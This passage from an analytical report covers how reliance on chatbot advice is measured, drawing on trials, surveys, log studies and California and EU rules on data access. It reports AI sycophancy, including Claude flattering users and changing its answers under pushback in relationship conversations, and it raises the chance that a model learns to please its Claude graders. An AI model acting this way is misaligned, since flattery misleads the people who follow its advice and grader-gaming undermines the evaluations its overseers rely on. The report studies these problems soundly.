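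People were most likely to follow health advice (73.0%), then relationship advice (70.5%) and career advice (64.8%). All three rates are below the overall rate of 75.6%, presumably because the two analyses used different bases.

The result that has attracted the most concern is that Luettgau and colleagues found no clear difference between how often people said they had followed high-stakes and low-stakes advice. A language model rated the stakes of the main piece of advice in each conversation by how consequential it was, how hard to reverse and how long it would take. People said they had followed more than 60% of the advice with high or very high stakes. The researchers conclude that users don't rely on chatbots less when more depends on the outcome. This is a little stronger than the evidence, since their estimate leaned towards less following at higher stakes and narrowly missed statistical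 significance. The severity of the problem did make a difference, as people followed advice most often on moderately severe problems and least often on the most severe ones, though still 62% of the time.

All of these figures are self-reported, and Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that participants may misremember or want to give the expected answer. Participants could also truthfully say they followed the advice after acting on only a small part of it. A 20-minute conversation may contain a dozen suggestions, and someone might take a walk at lunchtime but ignore a recommendation to change careers. Consistent with this, people were more likely to report following advice when the chatbot had made more suggestions.

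Discussing a problem with the chatbot did not improve well-being more than discussing a hobby did. On a score that combined questionnaires on mood, sleep, health and social life, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower immediately after the conversation, and two to three weeks later there was no clear difference. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but so did people who followed suggestions about their hobbies, so motivated people may be more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better. In every group, about 6% to 8% crossed a screening threshold for depression or anxiety. The trial had no group that skipped the conversation, so it can't show whether talking to a chatbot was better or worse than doing nothing.

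### Measuring the work people hand over

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, tried to estimate the missing comparison by simulation. They recorded the keystrokes and screens of 40 freelance developers who built small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Software divided each recording into steps. For every step that involved AI, a language model then worked out the steps an average person would have needed without it. The score is the share of steps that AI saved:

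offloading score = (m − n) / m

Here n is the number of steps the developer took and m is the number in the simulated version without AI. If the developer took 6 steps and the simulated version took 10, the score would be 0.4.

Half of the developers had one hour and half had four. Earlier research has found that people rely on tools more under time pressure, so a good measure of reliance should be higher for the one-hour group. Scores on the new measure averaged 0.451 for the one-hour group and 0.308 for the four-hour group, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. The developers' own ratings of their mental effort hardly differed between the groups. The older measure, the share of AI-written code they kept, was about three times as high in the one-hour group, but with only 40 people the researchers couldn't rule out chance. The older measure therefore seems less sensitive, though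 this result doesn't show that it failed.

People who checked a sample of the simulated steps rated more than 85% of them plausible. But the simulation describes an average person, and Maria may not be one. The score also measures how much effort the chatbot saves, not whether it changes the decision. Without a chatbot, Maria might have read three articles, called the clinic and then rested for two weeks. The chatbot would then have saved her most of that work without changing the outcome. For a decision about a marriage, it isn't clear what the steps are, or whether skipping some of them counts as a saving.

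### Choosing an adviser is not obeying one

Park and colleagues studied what makes people want an AI's advice. Their 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Three AI advisers replied to each. For someone who puts family first, one adviser recommended keeping the family time because children need their parents around. Another recommended the same choice because it would leave the person free for a bigger job later. The third recommended the promotion because the money would help the family.

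Participants picked the third kind of adviser, which shared their values but recommended the opposite choice, 40% of the time. They picked the adviser that matched them on both counts 31% of the time and the one that matched only their decision 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an alternative view based on what they care about. But 60% of selections went to the two advisers that recommended the expected choice. The researchers also inferred that choice from the questionnaire, and some family-minded participants may already have wanted the promotion.

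The same study shows a clearer gap between consulting an AI and letting it act for you. Participants considered six tasks, including replying to an apology and screening job candidates. They turned down all three advisers 12% of the time when choosing whom to consult, and 38% of the time when choosing whom to let act for them. For a separate set of tasks, drafting messages to friends, the figure was 27%. All the tasks were hypothetical and nobody had to act on a reply, so the study can't show how often people follow advice.

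Some evidence suggests that people weigh the reasons they get. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people adopted an AI's moral advice less often when it came with bad justifications. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, however, there was no clear link between how safe participants rated the advice and whether they followed it. An exploratory analysis found that people followed advice more often when the chatbot flattered them.

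### Reading the outcome in the chat itself

Some users come back and tell the chatbot what happened. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such reports in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They were studying what they call disempowerment, in which a person comes to hold false beliefs, makes moral judgments that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. A small Claude model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest for their risk of disempowerment.

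Where the risk was moderate or severe, the larger model also checked for signs that it had materialized. For actions, a typical sign was a user saying they had sent a message Claude had drafted and then expressing regret, as in "I should have listened to my own intuition". For beliefs, the signs included a user telling Claude that it had opened their eyes and then acting on a false belief, such as by ending a relationship or cancelling a subscription.

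The model detected signs of regretted or unwanted actions in 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 270, and signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048%, or about 720. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a likely lower bound. Someone who sends a message and loses a friend may never return to the chat to mention it, and because the researchers could examine only one conversation at a time, they would miss regret expressed in a new one.

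False alarms, by contrast, would inflate the count. The researchers' summaries cover 13,172 conversations with at least a moderate risk of handing over actions. If the model wrongly flagged signs of a regretted action in just 2% of them, those errors alone would produce about 260 cases. In tests, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a person's on a four-level scale, but that standard is too loose to rule out such an error rate. The true figure could therefore be above or below 0.018%.

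Even a precise figure would count only reliance that went wrong. A user who sent Claude's draft and was pleased with the result relied on it just as much but would not be among the 270. The study describes many conversations in which users asked what to say, answered "perfect" and soon returned for the next instruction. These users appear to have acted on the advice, though a transcript can't confirm it. Such patterns were most common in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

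### Do chatbots replace doctors?

Some health surveys come closer than most to measuring reliance because they ask what people did next. In KFF's poll of early 2026, 58% of adults who had used AI for physical health said they followed up with a doctor or other provider. Among those who had used it for mental health, 42% said they followed up with a mental health professional.

One poll can't show a trend, though TechTarget's *42% of patients using AI for health don't follow up* treated the 42% of physical-health users who didn't follow up as a startling one. Not following up doesn't necessarily mean replacing a doctor with AI, since many people ask about things that don't require a doctor. According to HealthDay, 59% of the recent users in the Gallup survey had asked AI about nutrition or exercise. Others had already been to the doctor and wanted help understanding what they heard. A follow-up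 visit also doesn't show that someone ignored the chatbot, which may have told them to go.

KFF's later poll found that 36% of people who get health information from social media check it with a doctor at least most of the time. This figure can't be compared directly with the 58% because the two questions differ. Someone who looked up ten symptoms and saw a doctor about one of them could count towards the 58% but would not count towards the 36%.

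In West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, Gallup asked whether information from AI had led people not to see a provider they "otherwise would have seen." The page lists 2,407 respondents. If they all come from the 5,660-person survey, they make up about 43% of it. A group of that size could explain how Gallup got from 14% of recent users to 14 million adults.

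This is the best of the survey questions because it includes the comparison that others leave out, but respondents have to make that comparison themselves. Maria would probably answer yes, since she cancelled an appointment after reading the chatbot's reply, even if she would have cancelled anyway because of the cost. In the same survey, 27% of recent users said they had turned to AI partly because they didn't want to pay for a visit.

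The question also doesn't show whether skipping a visit did any harm. Some of those people may have had a cold and not needed a doctor, while others may have missed something serious. AI can also prompt people to seek care. FOX 29's *AI shaping our health care decisions* reports that 22% in the Gallup survey thought it had helped them identify a concern sooner, while 19% felt it had let them skip a medical test. These answers don't show the net effect on visits.

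### When is following advice a mistake?

Following good advice does no harm, so a reliance figure means little without a figure for the quality of the advice.

Suppose 1,000 people each get one piece of advice, and 75% follow it whether it is good or bad.

| Share of advice that is good | Follow good advice | Follow bad advice | Reject good advice | Reject bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 675 | 75 | 225 | 25 |
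| 60% | 450 | 300 | 150 | 100 |

The reliance figure is 75% in both rows, but four times as many people follow bad advice in the second. If a campaign cut reliance from 75% to 50%, 25 fewer people would follow bad advice from the better chatbot, but 225 fewer would follow its good advice. For the worse chatbot, those figures would be 100 and 150. Whether the campaign would be worthwhile depends on how much harm the bad advice does.

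Whether high reliance on AI is good news depends partly on what people would have done otherwise, because imperfect advice can still improve on a bad plan. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* describes research by the finance scholar Taha Choukhmane, who found that following AI advice would bring people's saving, spending and investing closer to what is optimal in standard economic models. The advice was weaker on some points, such as how to adjust spending after a change in income. By that standard, relying more on AI would help many people with their savings.

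Luettgau and colleagues reviewed the messages their safety software had flagged and judged that 0.09% of the chatbot's messages contained potentially harmful advice. Without the filter that blocked these messages, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. So nearly all the advice that people followed in this trial had passed a check for harm, though that doesn't show the advice was useful.

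### Judging advice that has no right answer

That check depended on people agreeing about what is harmful, and they often didn't. To train the software, Luettgau and colleagues had doctors, therapists, career coaches and other professionals grade examples of advice from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.35 for medical advice, 0.25 for careers, 0.23 for relationships and only 0.11 for mental health. The researchers then discarded the grades of people who agreed least with their colleagues, along with examples the graders disagreed about. The finished software separated safe from harmful advice with 96% accuracy, but that figure covers only the remaining examples and excludes those in the middle of the scale.

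Experts can also compare pieces of advice without deciding which is correct. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked replies from language models above the most popular replies on Reddit, overall and for effectiveness and warmth. The rankings are useful evidence about how the advice reads, but the experts couldn't see what happened next, and a warm and sensible reply can still be wrong for the person who follows it. The comparison with Reddit also doesn't show that a chatbot gives better advice than a friend who knows both partners.

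Sharma and colleagues consider reliance on a chatbot a problem when it leads to false beliefs or to choices that don't fit the person's own values. They see deferring to a chatbot as no worse in itself than deferring to a doctor. They also consider losing a skill harmless unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or live by their values. Their example of a harmless loss is someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS.

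Cheng and colleagues worry more about how people reach a decision. They argue that questions such as whether to leave a relationship often need time and rethinking, and that a confident answer can cut that process short. People who keep asking for verdicts may get worse at forming their own. On this view, a woman who leaves her husband because a chatbot told her to has lost something even if leaving was right for her. Cheng and colleagues did not measure such losses, but the coding study gives their concern some support, since developers who handed over more work generally understood their code less well. However, some who relied heavily on AI understood their code well because they had used the AI to learn, which is why Padmakumar and colleagues say that the right amount of reliance depends on the user's goal.

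The two views disagree about whether it matters who does the thinking if the choice fits the person's values. More data could show whether frequent users become worse at deciding for themselves, but it won't settle this disagreement.

Users' ratings can't settle it either. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with at least a moderate risk of disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Conversations in which people had adopted false beliefs were also rated above average, while those with signs of a regretted action were rated well below. Regret is more informative than a rating because people are judging by their own standards after seeing the result. But people who never discover that they were misled have no reason to regret it, and people can regret a sensible decision that turned out badly by chance. Regret also depends on when researchers ask, since someone who leaves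 a partner on a chatbot's advice may regret it after a month and be glad of it after a year.

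## What would measurement need to deliver to guide safety priorities?

Suppose a company has time to fix one fault in its chatbot before the next release, and must choose between flattering answers about relationships and careless answers about medicines. To choose well, it would need to estimate how much harm each fault does:

expected harm = people asking × times each person asks × chance of a bad answer × chance of acting on it × severity

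If a million people each ask about a subject twice a year, 5% of the answers are bad, people act on half of the bad ones, and acting on a bad answer costs $200 on average, the expected harm is $10 million a year. Severity doesn't have to be measured in dollars, but it needs the same unit for every subject, and there is no agreed unit for comparing a lost friendship with a missed diagnosis.

| Term | Best evidence today | How usable it is |
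|---|---|---|
| People asking | Random-sample surveys, such as the finding that about 15% of US adults ask AI whether to see a doctor | Good for health in the US, poor for money, work and family matters |
| Times each person asks | Company logs and questions about weekly or daily use | Rough estimates for a few subjects |
| Chance of a bad answer | Anthropic's sycophancy rates, and safety ratings from the UK trial of personal advice | Some use for comparing subjects, but each covers one kind of bad answer |
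| Chance of acting on it | People's own reports, without a proper comparison group | Mostly a guess |
| Severity | Individual cases | A guess |

If each of the five estimates could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are unrelated, the result could easily be off by a factor of nearly five. Ranking subjects is easier than calculating a total, because errors that affect every subject equally cancel out. For example, a survey that misses a third of the people who ask for advice on every subject still puts the subjects in the right order.

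Averages can also understate harm when the people who ask most often would lose the most from bad advice. Imagine that 900 people ask once each and would lose one unit of well-being by following bad advice, while 100 people in crisis ask 20 times each and would lose ten units each time. The average person asks 2.9 times and would lose 1.9 units each time, so multiplying the averages gives a potential loss of 5.5 units per person. Calculating the loss for each group first and then averaging across all 1,000 people gives 20.9 units, nearly four times as much. Researchers therefore need figures for each group, especially for people in distress.

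### Why Anthropic chose relationships

Anthropic made a choice like this in 2026, when it decided where to train Claude against sycophancy. It combined the number of guidance conversations on each subject with the share in which Claude was sycophantic, which roughly covers the first three terms of the formula. Relationship conversations made up 12% of guidance conversations, and Claude was sycophantic in 25% of them, or about 3% of all guidance conversations. The overall sycophancy rate was 9%, so relationships accounted for about a third of sycophantic guidance conversations.

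Spirituality, with its higher rate of 38%, would have had to make up about 8% of guidance conversations to produce as many sycophantic ones.

This ranking treats every sycophantic conversation as equally harmful. The next table shows how much more harmful the average sycophantic conversation in another subject would have to be for that subject to match relationships in total harm. Figures marked with an asterisk are invented for illustration.

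| Subject | Conversations per 1,000 seeking guidance | Sycophancy rate | Sycophantic conversations | Severity needed to match relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 120 | 25% | 30 | 1 |
| Health | 270 | 6%* | 16 | 1.9 |
| Spirituality | 20* | 38% | 8 | 4 |
| Law | 40* | 6%* | 2.4 | 12.5 |

On these numbers, health would be the top priority if a sycophantic answer about health did twice as much harm on average as one about relationships. That could easily be true. Most flattery about a diet plan does little damage, but if one case in 1,000 is 5,000 times as bad as the rest, it raises the average sixfold. Sycophantic answers about law would have to do even more harm on average for law to come first, but they can also have serious consequences. A person who misses an immigration deadline because a chatbot endorsed their plan could lose the right to stay in a country.

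The chance that people act on advice probably matters less to the ranking of topics than the severity of harm. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people reported following health and relationship advice about equally often. Severity could differ between topics by a factor of ten or more, so better estimates of it would probably improve the ranking most.

A chatbot's answer can also be bad without being sycophantic, for example by giving the wrong dose of a child's medicine. Anthropic found people asking about medication doses, infant care, immigration and credit card debt, and some said they were using AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. For them, a mistake could be more serious because nobody else is likely to catch it. Anthropic plans separate evaluations for these high-stakes subjects.

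A company may do more good by starting with a smaller problem it knows how to fix than with the biggest one.

### What the training changed

Anthropic first looked at what made relationship conversations different. People pushed back against Claude in 21% of them, compared with an average of 15% in other subjects. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without.

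However, more frequent pushback explains very little of the high sycophancy rate in conversations about relationships, which was 16 percentage points above the overall rate. If pushback adds 9 points to the rate, having it in another 6% of conversations adds only about half a point. Anthropic also mentions that Claude hears only one side of the story, which may matter more.

Anthropic then created artificial conversations about relationships in which users pushed back in typical ways, such as criticizing Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two answers to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles for the model.

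Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations that people had shared through the feedback button, in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. The new model read the earlier replies as if it had written them, which made it harder to change course. On this test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations, and the rate also fell across guidance conversations overall. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had changed its answer under pressure, while Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy but pointed out the anxious thoughts the user had described.

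Anthropic says that many things change between one model and the next, so it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data. It could find out by training two otherwise identical models, one with the data and one without, but that would be expensive. The test was also deliberately difficult, so its results don't show how often the new models are sycophantic in ordinary use. Claude models did the grading, so a new model could have scored better partly by learning to give answers that Claude graders score highly.

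The results also don't show whether users were harmed less. Anthropic suggests interviewing people after they receive guidance, which would give some evidence of whether they acted on it and what happened.

### Why a survey can't track rare crises

OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent is a good example of a figure that an ordinary survey can't check. For a simple random sample, the number of people needed is

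n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected share and d is the margin of error. Estimating a 0.15% rate to within 0.05 percentage points takes 1.96² × 0.0015 × 0.9985 / 0.0005², or about 23,000 people.

A real survey would need more than 23,000 people, because weighting makes the results less precise. Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults had a margin of error of 1.6 points, the same as a simple random sample of about 3,750. If weighting had the same effect here, the survey would need about 31,000 people. All of them would have to be ChatGPT users, so the pollster would have to contact many more adults than that.

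A poll of 2,000 users would find three cases on average. By chance alone, it would find none about one time in 20, and six or more about one time in 12. If it found exactly three, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.44%. An increase from two cases one year to five the next would therefore be poor evidence of a real change, even though the count would have more than doubled.

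False yeses, which distort estimates of rare behavior most, would add to the error however large the sample.

Company logs cover enough people to measure rare crises, but the companies' classifiers make mistakes that outsiders can't check. The most practical way to count these crises is probably to have trained people review a random sample of logged conversations, including some the classifier did not flag. Surveys are better suited to common behavior, such as asking a chatbot whether to see a doctor.

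### A study that could supply the missing numbers

The best design for measuring common behavior would combine surveys with chat histories. Researchers would recruit people at random, survey them, and ask them to link their histories from every chatbot they use.

Something similar already exists for web browsing. *GESIS Surf* (Ramirez, Mangold and Stier, 2026) describes a browser extension from GESIS, a German social science institute. More than 1,000 members of a research panel have taken part over more than two years, and researchers can link participants' browsing to their survey answers. The extension can save pages as the person saw them. For sensitive sites, it removes details before any data leaves the person's computer. Members can also switch on a private mode, which ends after 15 minutes.

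The extension works in desktop browsers, so a chatbot study would need another way to collect conversations from phone apps. It would also miss conversations in private mode, which people would be most likely to use for the questions they least want anyone to see.

| Part of the design | What it fixes | What it costs | Privacy risk it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the population | Dependence on volunteers or on one company's users | A great many invitations, since most people refuse | Researchers hold contact details |
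| Linked histories from several chatbots | Poor memory, and advice split between products | Extra payments and software for each company's files | Intimate chats become tied to a known person, and may describe relatives who never agreed to take part |
| Shared definitions | Differences that come only from how studies define advice | Companies must change their categories, which interrupts existing trends | Almost none |
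| Audited classifiers | Unknown error rates | Trained people must label thousands of chats | Strangers read private messages |
| Follow-up on what people did | Confusing asking with acting | Repeated interviews, with some people dropping out | Researchers hold records of medical, financial and family decisions |
| Extra minors and people in distress | Too few cases in the groups with most to lose | Screening, parental consent and staff who can respond to an emergency | A list of vulnerable people, and parents who might learn what a child asked |
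| Repetition on a fixed schedule | Changes in wording that look like trends | Funding for many years | A longer history makes a person easier to identify |

Getting people to link their chats would be the hardest part. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, about 27% of established weekly ChatGPT users donated their histories. At that rate, getting 5,000 linked histories would require surveying about 19,000 chatbot users, or roughly 37,000 adults if half of adults use chatbots. Paying each adult $10 for the survey, the middle of Pew's range, would cost $370,000 before any payment for the histories.

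But the people who refused would still have answered the survey, and most donation studies don't have such answers. Researchers could see whether those who refused were older, lonelier or more likely to say they ask for advice, and adjust for those differences. They still couldn't tell whether the people who refused had more to hide than similar people who agreed.

Sampling extra people in distress would make rare problems easier to measure, but would require a lot of screening. Suppose a short question could pick out a high-risk 5% of chatbot users, of whom 2.4% are in crisis, compared with 0.03% of everyone else. About 9,300 full interviews, including about 2,900 with people in the high-risk group, could then match the precision of 23,000. To find those 2,900 people, researchers would have to put the short question to about 58,000 users.

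If people share only labels derived from their chats, as in the study by Cheng and colleagues, nobody can find the classifier's mistakes later. As a compromise, researchers could collect labels from everyone and ask a random subset for separate permission to read some of their conversations.

Even careful interviews wouldn't show what people would have done without the chatbot. Researchers could ask randomly chosen members not to ask chatbots for advice for a month, then compare their decisions with the other members'. Many would probably consult a chatbot anyway when something important came up, and it would be wrong to ask someone in crisis to stop if they had no other source of help.

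### Who should be able to see company data

People can download and share their own chat histories, so a linked panel needs little help from companies. But counting rare crises requires company logs, and lawmakers, researchers and businesses disagree about who should have access to them.

In June 2026, a California bill on children's use of chatbots would have let the state's attorney general share parts of companies' safety audits with outside researchers. CalChamber (2026), the state's main business lobby, wrote in a letter that it opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. It argued that the bill defined "qualified researcher" so broadly that people with competing interests could obtain trade secrets. It also warned that companies would write less candid risk assessments if they had to publish them, and that auditors had no clear standard for judging emotional harm or excessive sycophancy.

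The last objection is serious, because even professionals agreed only weakly about which advice was harmful in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues. Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason to withhold counts, since outsiders could learn little about how a model works from the number of people who ask about suicide.

CalChamber also says safety programs should put resources toward the risks most likely to cause significant harm. This is the same reasoning as the expected-harm formula, but outsiders can't check a company's ranking without seeing the numbers behind it. CalChamber suggests publishing industry-wide trends or high-level summaries instead, but an industry average could hide one chatbot with an unusually high rate of bad answers.

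Published counts can mislead too, because a company that looks harder for problems will find more of them. If two chatbots each have 1,000 users in crisis, and one company's classifier catches 80% of them while the other's catches 40%, the companies will report 800 and 400. Readers could conclude that the second chatbot is safer. A useful reporting rule would require companies to publish their classifiers' error rates and total number of users along with the count.

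### What the law provided by December 2026

California's first law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), will require companies to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention starting July 1, 2027. They must state how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The office will publish data from the reports.

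The reports aren't allowed to contain anything else, so they won't include the number of people referred, their ages or the company's total number of users. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* describes a draft that would instead have required companies to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject. The final law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts but, as the Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* points out, offers no guidance on which methods are suitable.

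The law defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, such as meeting a user's social needs and keeping up a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect this definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots. Covering them matters because most people who want advice don't go to an app sold as a companion. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying to write exemptions for some of their key products into state safety rules. A reporting rule with such an exemption could miss much of the advice people get from chatbots.

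California's second law, Adam's Law, requires companies to assess risks to children from July 2027 and to have their first independent audits by 2029, or before launch for later products (signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032. Each company must publish a high-level summary, but any full report the attorney general obtains is confidential.

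Lawmakers removed most of what would have helped outside researchers. The version of the bill that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in July required risk assessments to draw on data from actual use, and gave qualified researchers a way to obtain anonymized, aggregated audit data (*SB 1119*, 2026). The signed text contains neither provision. It also omits a yearly public report from the attorney general, which earlier versions included (CalMatters, 2026).

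The European Union offers a broader right of access. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) describes two routes under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online services with at least 45 million monthly EU users. Researchers can get publicly available data, and vetted researchers can also request data that isn't public. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, gives libraries of public posts as an example of publicly available data. Chatbot conversations are mostly private, so researchers studying advice would usually need the second route.

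ChatGPT came under the stricter rules of the EU's Digital Services Act on August 31, 2026. It was the first AI chatbot to do so, according to *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026). The European Commission gave OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the additional obligations (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026), so in December 2026 it was too early to know what data researchers would get.

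The European Commission (2025) requires researchers to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and request only the data they need to study "systemic risks". A study of how often ChatGPT gives dangerous health advice might qualify, but a general count of people asking about their careers might not.

Researchers may also struggle to learn what they can ask for. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* notes that companies' data catalogs don't have to be complete, and that it is unclear whether the rules cover information a company has inferred. A classifier's label marking a conversation as advice-seeking would be inferred information. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) also reports that researchers with experience of the process found significant barriers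 in practice.

The US Federal Trade Commission can demand information from companies, and in September 2025 it voted to order seven chatbot companies to explain, among other things, how they enforce their age limits and use personal information from conversations. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave them 45 days to respond. The agency does not appear to have published any findings by December 2026, so any answers it received have not helped outside researchers.

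### Acting before the numbers arrive

Some lawmakers argue that the known cases are serious enough to justify rules now. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) cites mental health practitioners whose patients appeared to get worse through chatbot use, with results including delusions, self-harm and suicide. Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

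The expected-harm formula partly supports this view. When the possible harm is a death, a cheap safeguard can be worthwhile even if such deaths are very rare. If a government values preventing a death at $10 million, a safeguard that costs $1 million a year is worth having if it prevents at least one death every ten years. The government can make that case without knowing how many people ask chatbots for advice, but it needs a reason to think the safeguard works.

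Individual cases can't show whether chatbots cause more crises than they prevent, or which safeguard would help most. Those questions matter more when a rule affects many people. Adam's Law limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day with a company's companion chatbots unless a parent changes the settings. The limit could protect a child who is becoming dependent, but it could also cut off one who is using the chatbot to figure out how to tell an adult about abuse. Whether it does more good than harm depends partly on how many children are in each position.

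Lawmakers have good reason to require cheap safeguards, such as referrals to a crisis line, without waiting for better figures. The case for broad restrictions depends much more on measurement. Safeguards and research can proceed together, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026) notes that many existing studies call for both further research and guardrails.

Measurement is most useful if it begins before a rule takes effect. Most of the duties in Adam's Law start in July 2027, so researchers have until then to record a baseline of how California's children use chatbots. The first crisis-referral reports should cover 2026, which will provide part of that baseline. But they won't include ages, so they can't show whether any later change happened among the children the law is meant to protect.
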